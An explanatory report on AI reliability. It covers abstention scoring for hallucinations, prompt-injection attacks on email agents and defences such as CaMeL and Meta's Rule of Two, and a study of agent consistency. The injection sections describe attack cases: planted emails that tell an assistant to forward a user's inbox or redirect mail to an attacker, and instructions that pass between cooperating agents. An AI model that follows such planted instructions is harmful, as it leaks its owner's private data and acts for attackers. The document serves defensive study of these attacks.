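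A February 2026 experiment tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer that cared about its accuracy score would leave it out. With an open rubric and a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

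The authors also report that the safeguard helps when there is no penalty. However, abstaining is pointless in that condition, so they used a different procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Current scores when wrong answers cost points

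*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that already penalises wrong answers. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs it and used a language-model agent to write the original 6,000 questions, which cover six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%.

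The October 2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* show how much the penalty for wrong answers matters. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score is 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon about 45 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2, though models told of the higher penalty might decline to answer more often.

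Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and left about half without a full answer.

Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a best accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17% on a previous set of questions. Both records have since improved, even though version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the scores, because across 86 models the results on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

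### What abstaining costs

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models decline to answer. Its software picks a random subject from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks the model for a short overview that includes three details, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. The paper tested 25 models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5-mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%.

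Whether that is too much depends on which questions a model declines. When GPT-oss-20B did answer, about half of its answers failed a check against a description of the subject, so declining did little to filter out the questions it couldn't handle. Only 8% of GPT-5-mini's answers failed. The full GPT-5 model had the same failure rate but declined only 10% of the questions, so it was as reliable as GPT-5-mini while answering far more often. The check agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

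### Measuring disagreement and setting a limit on errors

An operator who wants a system to abstain at the right moments needs some signal of uncertainty. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used to detect hallucinations, measures how far repeated answers to one question differ in meaning:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks words.
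2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" count as one.
3. The software calculates the entropy of the groups: it multiplies each group's share of the answers by the logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign.

Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if ten answers all mean the same thing, about 0.33 if they split nine to one, 1.03 if they split five, three and two, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. The system abstains when the entropy is above a chosen cutoff. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested is a version of this idea that needs less computation.

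Semantic entropy works best on errors that vary from one attempt to the next, such as made-up birthdays. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times and get a perfect score for consistency. Agreement between different models doesn't prove an answer is true either, since all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names. Checking an answer against a source, where one exists, can catch such errors.

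The operator still has to choose a cutoff for the entropy, and conformal methods choose it from data. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to abstention. In a simple version, the operator collects 999 questions with known answers, runs the system on them, and raises the required level of agreement until the system gives at most 49 wrong answers. Adding one to both the number of wrong answers and the number of questions gives at most 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The chance that the system will answer the next question wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over the sets of questions the operator might have collected.

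This guarantee holds for any model, however poor its confidence estimates. But it requires the new question to be exchangeable with the collected ones, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. A shop that collected its questions in summer loses the guarantee when Christmas shoppers ask different ones, and an attacker can break it by deliberately picking unusual questions. The shop also has to repeat the procedure when it changes the model.

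The 5% limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. A system that answers only 10% of questions could get half of those answers wrong and still stay within the limit. The guarantee is also an average over all topics, so the system could get warranty questions wrong much more often than delivery questions.

### Training a model to abstain

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to recognise questions that lack the information needed to answer them, such as a maths problem with a missing value. They trained it first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns to favour those that earn the most reward. On unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model also identified what was missing. On answerable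 questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.

Refusals on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. On answerable questions, unjustified refusals rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and accuracy increased from 48.8% to 57.2%. The result depended heavily on the rewards. Without the −1 penalty, the model refused 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy fell below its starting level.

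Unlike the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, these rewards score a wrong answer to an answerable question higher than "I don't know", so a model that recognises the question as answerable should always guess. *Abstain-R1* therefore teaches a model to notice defective questions, but gives little reason to expect it to admit when it doesn't know a fact, such as someone's birthday.

Other research suggests that models have internal signs of uncertainty that their answers don't always show. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote its first word, the study measured how much more strongly the model favoured the start of an answer than the start of a phrase like "I don't know". This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models still leaned towards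 answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

The researchers traced this to a small set of components inside each model. Some act early in the computation and push towards an answer. Others push towards abstaining, but they act later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier push. A small separate program that read these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did. However, the program needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models do not have.

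### Who sets the threshold

The scoring rule does not set t, and no single value suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any t above zero.

The operator of a product can work out t from costs. Suppose that, compared with sending the customer to the helpdesk, a correct automatic reply saves a shop $4 and a wrong one costs it an extra $36. The penalty is then 36/4, or 9, and t is 0.9. The shop would need a higher t for questions where a mistake costs more, and the customer might also prefer a higher t, since they may bear part of the cost.

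This calculation isn't possible for a benchmark that serves many users. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a single threshold, t, by averaging the score over every t from 0 to 1. The model states its confidence, s, along with its answer. A right answer scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). An error stated with 90% confidence loses about 1.4 points, and one at 99% loses about 3.6. They prove that a model maximises its expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. Giving every threshold equal weight is still a choice, and they allow for other weights where safety is critical.

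### Whether stated confidence can be relied on

The rule works only if a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and Grok-3, which are no longer recent, on mathematics, medical and factual questions. They found severe overconfidence even among the strongest. Asking for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, or correcting the stated confidence figures afterwards, made those figures more reliable. In all but one case, the four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough to score above zero at the higher penalties.

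These tests cover single answers. An agent also needs to judge whether it will finish a whole task, and good calibration on trivia does not show that it can make that judgment.

### Whether better grading would change deployed products

Kalai and colleagues have shown that ordinary grading gives developers a reason to leave out a safeguard and that open rubrics remove that reason, but not that any developer has changed its product in response. In their data, part of the benefit also seems to depend on telling the model about the penalty. GPT-5 scored 0.05 at a penalty of 1 when the question did not mention the penalty, and 0.18 when it did. They acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a model could learn to be careful in graded tests and keep guessing elsewhere. Operators can partly address this by putting the confidence threshold in the standing instructions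 that the harness sends with every request.

Scoring of this kind shows some signs of catching on. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as quoted in the preprint, hallucination benchmarks had struggled to gain traction, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes AA-Omniscience among its measures of factuality. The lowest hallucination rate fell during 2026, which fits the idea that developers respond to such scores, but they may have had other reasons to reduce errors, including customer complaints. A developer could test the idea by changing the scoring it uses to select models and comparing error and refusal rates in ordinary conversations before and after.

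## An email assistant that reads hostile messages

A model that admits what it doesn't know can still follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose an assistant reads its owner's incoming mail and can open private files and send messages. Anyone who knows the owner's address can send text that the model will read. Planting instructions in that text is called indirect prompt injection, whereas in a direct injection the user types them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a typical indirect case, in which a spam message contains instructions for the assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The owner does not have to click on anything.

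### Instructions and data in one stream

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent safeguard. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes the weakness to software joining trusted requests and untrusted text into one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The harness can put a warning before an email, but the warning becomes part of the same sequence, and the model may not give it the intended weight.

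Filtering out the instructions is also hard because legitimate emails often contain them. "Please send the signed contract to our lawyer by Friday" may be a request the owner wants the assistant to act on, or it may come from a thief. To tell which, the assistant needs to know who wrote the message and what the owner intended, and the wording may reveal neither.

### What AgentDojo measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that most research on these attacks now uses. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank, each with tools the agent can call. The 97 user tasks include paying a bill and summarising a day's appointments. The benchmark pairs each attacker goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account, with every user task in the same setting. The bank's 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals make 144 attack cases,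 and the four settings together have 629.

The benchmark reports three figures:

- **Utility without attack** is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful on the attacker's behalf.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

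Ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards, because a language model acting as judge might follow the same planted instruction as the agent.

All three figures matter, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. In the 2024 tests, more capable models were often easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it, so a low rate can mean that a model lacks ability, not that it resists attacks.

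### Training, marking and filtering

Developers can train a model to rank its sources of instructions, so that the user's request outweighs anything in a tool's output. The harness can mark or encode untrusted text to make its origin clearer, or repeat the user's request after it. A separate classifier can look for injections and block them, though most of its alarms will be false where hostile mail is rare. These defences generally depend on learned behaviour, so they give no hard guarantee (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

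*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on AgentDojo, using the 2024 model GPT-4o. It also introduced and tested a "sanitizer", a language model that rewrites each tool's output to remove suspected instructions.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
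| Marking untrusted text | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The detector stopped most attacks but also halved the number of completed tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues see the sanitizer's perfect score partly as a sign that the benchmark is too easy. They argue that its attacks are weak and call for tests with attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. In a 2025 test, such attackers defeated most of the published defences they faced.

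Willison makes the same objection to probabilistic defences in general. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", 2025) accepts that hostile text may fool a model and limits what a fooled model can do. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern from 2023, which gives planning and reading to separate models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts of the system in detail. It works as follows:

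1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python and never sees the content of any email or file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It keeps their results in variables that the planning model cannot read.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model. This model has no tools. It can only return an answer, in a form the program specifies, such as an email address.
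4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags and either allows or denies the call. The policies are small Python functions.

The interpreter and the policies are deterministic checks, so even a cleverly worded email that changes the reading model's output can't make the interpreter drop a tag.

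### One request through the system

Willison uses the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the planning model might write:

```python
mail = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", mail, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="A reminder that we meet tomorrow.")
```

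The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted. It then gives the text to the reading model, which returns an address. Because the address came from the email, it carries the same tag. The policy for sending mail allows only recipients the user already trusts, so it compares the address with the user's contacts. If Bob is among them, the reminder goes out.

Now suppose the email also tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox. The reading model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tool for forwarding mail and the program has no line that does so, so the attack fails before the system checks any policy.

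A subtler attacker writes that Bob has a new address but gives the attacker's address instead. The reading model returns this valid address. Under the original dual-LLM pattern, the reminder would go to the attacker, a flaw the DeepMind researchers identified. In CaMeL, the policy blocks the reminder or prompts the user because the recipient is unknown and the address came from an untrusted email. It would do the same with Bob's real new address, because a tag records where a value came from, not whether it is true.

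The tag that lists permitted readers protects private files. If only the owner and her accountant may read a tax return, the policy can stop the program from sending it to anyone else, even a trusted contact. Without tags, splitting the models does little to keep data private. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case where hostile text makes the reading model quote private notes in a reply, and the program sends the reply as planned.

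### Lost tasks and added cost

No attack succeeded in CaMeL's published AgentDojo results with GPT-4o, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues quote because they could not fully reproduce them. The agent completed 53.6% of tasks without an attack and 54.5% under attack. Compared with the undefended model in the table above, it completed over a third fewer tasks without an attack and slightly more under attack. Most inboxes are much closer to the no-attack condition. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives a smaller increase of 1.88 times.

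The loss depends heavily on the planning model, which has to write a working program without seeing the data. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.9% of tasks, compared with 70.1% without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their own extension of CaMeL tends to shrink as models become more capable.

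A better planner can't rescue tasks that fail because of the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with more recent models. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with the policies off. Some tasks require actions that a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill using the details in a file.

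In 97 of the 144 banking cases they analysed, the attack needs a tool call that a program written for the user's task would never contain, so planning before reading is normally enough to stop it. The other 47 attacks can succeed within a legitimate plan, for example by changing the payee, so stopping them requires the policies.

There were exceptions even among the 97. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote its program from the user's request alone, as it should, but the program had a branch for each available tool, and the untrusted text in the file determined which branch ran. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

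Garby and colleagues built an agent that is about as useful as CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Its planning model can explicitly approve a particular untrusted value for a particular use. Each approval weakens the protection, and both successful attacks relied on such an approval. But the approvals are visible in the program, and the planner writes them before any hostile text arrives.

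Ma and Schmid make a different compromise in their own system. The planning model gets a short, cleaned summary of each document and a reference number instead of the full text, and a separate program checks the exact action before carrying it out. When there was no attack, the system completed 60.8% of tasks, about twice as many as their version of CaMeL, but 4 of 629 attacks (0.64%) succeeded.

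Public test results for this kind of separation come mainly from research prototypes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes two more, FIDES and RTBAS, which also label data by source. The paper also identifies a problem in long-running assistants when the harness condenses old messages to save space. If the summary loses its labels, later checks that rely on them cannot work. If the summary is given the least trusted label of anything in it, a single spam message can make a month of correspondence unusable for sensitive actions. Summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately avoids this.

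### What CaMeL cannot stop

An email may falsely state that a meeting has moved to Thursday. If the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the reading model will include the false statement, and no policy will block it, because the system is allowed to show users summaries of their own mail. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a worse case, in which a summary repeats a planted instruction and the user carries it out. CaMeL controls the actions a system takes through its tools, but other checks are needed to establish whether its answers are true.

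A similar limit applies when the user has told the agent to follow a document, because knowing where a value came from does not help if the request relies on that source. If someone asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file and an attacker has replaced the file, the agent does what its owner asked. Garby and colleagues note that such cases recur among the successful attacks against their own system and CaMeL.

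Another of CaMeL's recorded failures came from a fault in the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, as the user had asked, and AgentDojo scored the attack as successful because the attacker's text appeared in the answer.

The design also assumes that the user's request is safe, which can fail without the user's involvement when several agents work together, because one agent's output becomes another's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants. A coordinating agent got the records from a database agent and put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The database contained a planted instruction. The messaging agent's planner read this instruction as part of a trusted request and added an email to an outside address.

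Each agent had followed its own rules. The fix was to pass the instruction and the data through separate channels. On the paper's multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with separate channels. A tester who looked only at the fall from 12.9% to 0.2% could easily have missed the gap.

The tags can also miss leaks. A secret can influence a program by making it skip a line, but CaMeL's normal tracking only tags lines that run. Garby and colleagues show how a value still tagged as public can reveal whether an account balance exceeds some amount. Since hostile mail can't write the program, this may matter less in daily use than for anyone who claims a proof of security. The CaMeL paper gives no formal proof and lists one as future work.

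Policies that check one call at a time also can't express a rule such as "answer every complaint before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole program against such rules before the program runs. This step sometimes rejects a safe program because it has to allow for every path the program might take.

### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which recipients are trusted, who may read which file and what needs approval. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must specify these policies and keep them up to date. Willison is uneasy about this, and says he still finds such rules hard to think through after two decades in application security. It would be sensible for the assistant's supplier to write strict defaults and for an employer's security staff to adapt them, leaving the owner to maintain little more than a contact list.

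Large organisations may have hundreds of tools, each with its own policy. Tallam and Miller expect the rules to be duplicated and inconsistent, and suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file within the user's own account would need a quick confirmation, and sending mail or money would need the full set of checks. They did not test this proposal on CaMeL. Some sorting by risk seems necessary, because asking users to approve every action soon produces approval fatigue.

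CaMeL's attack success rate depends on which policies are in force, so a reported rate means little unless those policies are stated. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned policies off in their experiments because any particular choice would have been arbitrary.

### The Rule of Two

Meta offers a simpler rule for developers who don't want to build an interpreter. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should be able to do at most two of these three things in one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

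The email assistant has all three. Removing any one of them would stop the attack described at the start of this section, but each removal would have a different drawback.

| What the assistant gives up | How it then works | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers, including new customers |
| Private data | It runs in a test account without real mail or files | Almost everything an email assistant is for |
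| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

Restricting communication is probably the best tradeoff for most people, because the assistant can still read and draft, which is much of the work. Restricting whose messages it reads offers less protection than it seems to, because a trusted colleague can forward a hostile message or lose control of an account.

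The rule is easy to check from a list of the agent's permissions, but it applies to the whole session, so one message from a stranger restricts everything the assistant does until a new session starts. Meta allows an agent to change its permissions partway through, though. For example, it can research on the open web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. CaMeL tracks individual values instead, so it can let harmless actions continue.

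Any structural defence makes an agent somewhat less useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by eleven researchers whose patterns gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Meta cautions that its rule does not cover an agent's mistakes or misinformation in the agent's replies, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

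### Injection rates in 2026 system cards

Most deployed agents still depend at least partly on the model's own resistance to prompt injection. Some developers now measure this resistance and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported those for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported those for the three versions of GPT-5.6.

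| Model and date | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
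| Claude Opus 5, July | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, August | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

A single figure for a model's resistance to attack is misleading. Every attack on Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a computer through its screen. Buyers of an email assistant need a figure for email, measured with the tools and safeguards the product uses.

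Opus 5's 2.0% on Gray Swan's test is an encouraging drop from the 5.5% for Opus 4.8, released two months earlier. However, the zero for browsing doesn't show that the problem is gone. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, a zero would be consistent with about 2.3% of such scenarios being vulnerable. CaMeL's zero is different because the system's design also rules out untried attacks of the kind it covers.

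Comparing companies is harder still. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for slightly earlier models and found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings for Opus 4.8, OpenAI reported one for GPT-5.5, and Google published none for Gemini 3. The tests also used different attacks. TechRepublic stresses that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product.

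### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 1% chance of success per try, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier for a hundred tries. A persistent attacker can send a hundred emails at almost no cost, so an assistant that resists 99% of attacks would offer little protection against them.

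Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in Gray Swan's 2025 benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, the formula predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

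The likely reason is that vulnerability varies between situations. Suppose the average success rate is 1%. If every situation carries a 1% risk on each try, a hundred tries give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead one situation in a hundred falls to any attack and the rest resist them all, the average is still 1%, but further tries against the same situation gain the attacker nothing. Real systems seem to fall somewhere in between.

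This also makes it hard to convert one published figure into another. Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts could correspond to a single-attempt rate anywhere from about 0.13%, if different attempts almost never succeed on the same case, to 2.0%, if every attempt succeeds on every vulnerable case.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk. An attacker who sees which messages failed can improve the next one, so later attempts may succeed more often. Anthropic allowed for this in its browser tests by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. But the 1.4% is a share of all attacks, and the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

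The same dependence matters to a company whose assistant serves 10,000 inboxes. If an attacker sends one message to all of them and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of victims is 100. If the outcomes were independent, the actual number would nearly always be close to that. But every inbox uses the same model, so a message that works on one may work on most of the others. The same average could then mean that 99 campaigns fail and one succeeds in all 10,000 inboxes. Limiting how many messages the assistant may send to new recipients in an hour would reduce the damage in that case, whatever the injection rate.

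## Fifteen models run repeatedly on the same tasks

An agent can go wrong without any attacker. An airline's assistant might approve a refund, then refuse it when the same customer asks again in the same words. Most agent benchmarks report only one run of each task, so they cannot detect this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, published at the machine learning conference ICML, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how dependable 15 models are separately from how capable they are. They ran every task five times and then varied the conditions.

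### How the Princeton study worked

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. GPT-4 Turbo is one of the oldest, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are among the newest. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks.

GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and running code, and a program compares the final answer with the correct one. The study used the 165 questions in its validation set. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26. Such errors especially distort measurements of confidence, because an agent that solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key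 is wrong.

The researchers collected six kinds of evidence:

- **Repeated runs.** Each agent attempted every task five times. The temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing words, was zero. Reasoning models don't let customers change it, so they ran on their default settings.
- **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations.
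- **Tool faults.** Software made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2.
- **Altered interfaces.** A field called `flight_number` might become `flightNumber`, and 14:00 might become 2:00 PM.
- **Confidence.** After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how sure it was of having succeeded.
- **Rule violations.** GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules.

An earlier stage of the project covered 14 models, the number given in Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*. An earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, so the ICML version is the one to use where the figures differ.

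### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues identified four concerns that recur in how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcomes; types of action; order of actions; resources used |
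| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Accuracy with tool faults, altered interfaces or rewording, each divided by ordinary accuracy and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious is that? | Compliance; harm severity |

Tool predictability, as defined at the start, is closest to the study's consistency and robustness. The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

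### What outcome consistency rewards

Let p be the share of an agent's runs on one task that succeed. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is the same as (2p − 1)². The metric averages this over all tasks:

outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)²

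Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate. Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so p is 1 or 0 for every task and its score is 1. Agent B solves every task 80% of the time, so its score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Five successes in five tries at a random task (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
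| At least one success in five tries (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |

The last two rows are examples of pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. A developer who can check the results and keep the best one should care about pass@k and would prefer agent B. A customer service desk that gets the same request every day needs a high pass^k.

The two agents differ only when tasks repeat. On five different random tasks, each has a 33% chance of getting all five right. Agent A is still easier to manage, because its operator can learn which requests it fails and send those to staff.

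An agent that gets every task wrong every time also scores 1 for consistency, so the score means little without the accuracy beside it. In the GAIA results, some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they reliably failed them.

Using only five runs also makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true score of 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so the lowest score it can get on any task is 0.04. On average it scores 0.2. Agent B would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. The least consistent agents' scores rise the most, which narrows the gaps between models. Multiplying the average by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 removes the bias.

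### The other metrics

Trajectory consistency compares the types of action an agent takes in different runs and the order in which it takes them. If one run looks up the booking, checks the policy and issues the refund, and another checks the policy, looks up the booking and then issues the refund, both contain the same types of action and score 1 for type. The order score depends on how many insertions, deletions or substitutions it takes to turn one sequence into the other. Here it takes two changes to a sequence of three actions, so the score is 0.33. Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs.

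Calibration and discrimination are two ways for confidence to be useful. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on tasks it solves than on tasks it fails. Agent B could be perfectly calibrated by claiming 80% confidence every time, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which results to check.

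The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average, over all tasks, of the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Agent B would score 0.84 by always claiming 80%. Agent A could score 1 by claiming 100% on the tasks it solves and 0% on the others. These are after-the-fact ratings of whole tasks, whereas the abstention scores discussed earlier concern single answers.

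Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. Harm severity considers only the tasks with violations, gives the worst violation in each a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and subtracts the average weight from 1. The combined safety score is:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

If an agent breaks a rule in 4 tasks out of 100, three times slightly and once severely, compliance is 0.96, harm severity is 0.56 and the safety score is 0.98. A single severe violation barely lowers the safety score, so the separate compliance and harm severity figures are more informative. The weights are also lenient. The instructions to GPT-4o class exposing personal data as high severity, worth 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the formula treats those scores as medium and gives them half weight.

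### Small gains over 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases in the study, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas GAIA's open-ended web searches create more ways to fail.

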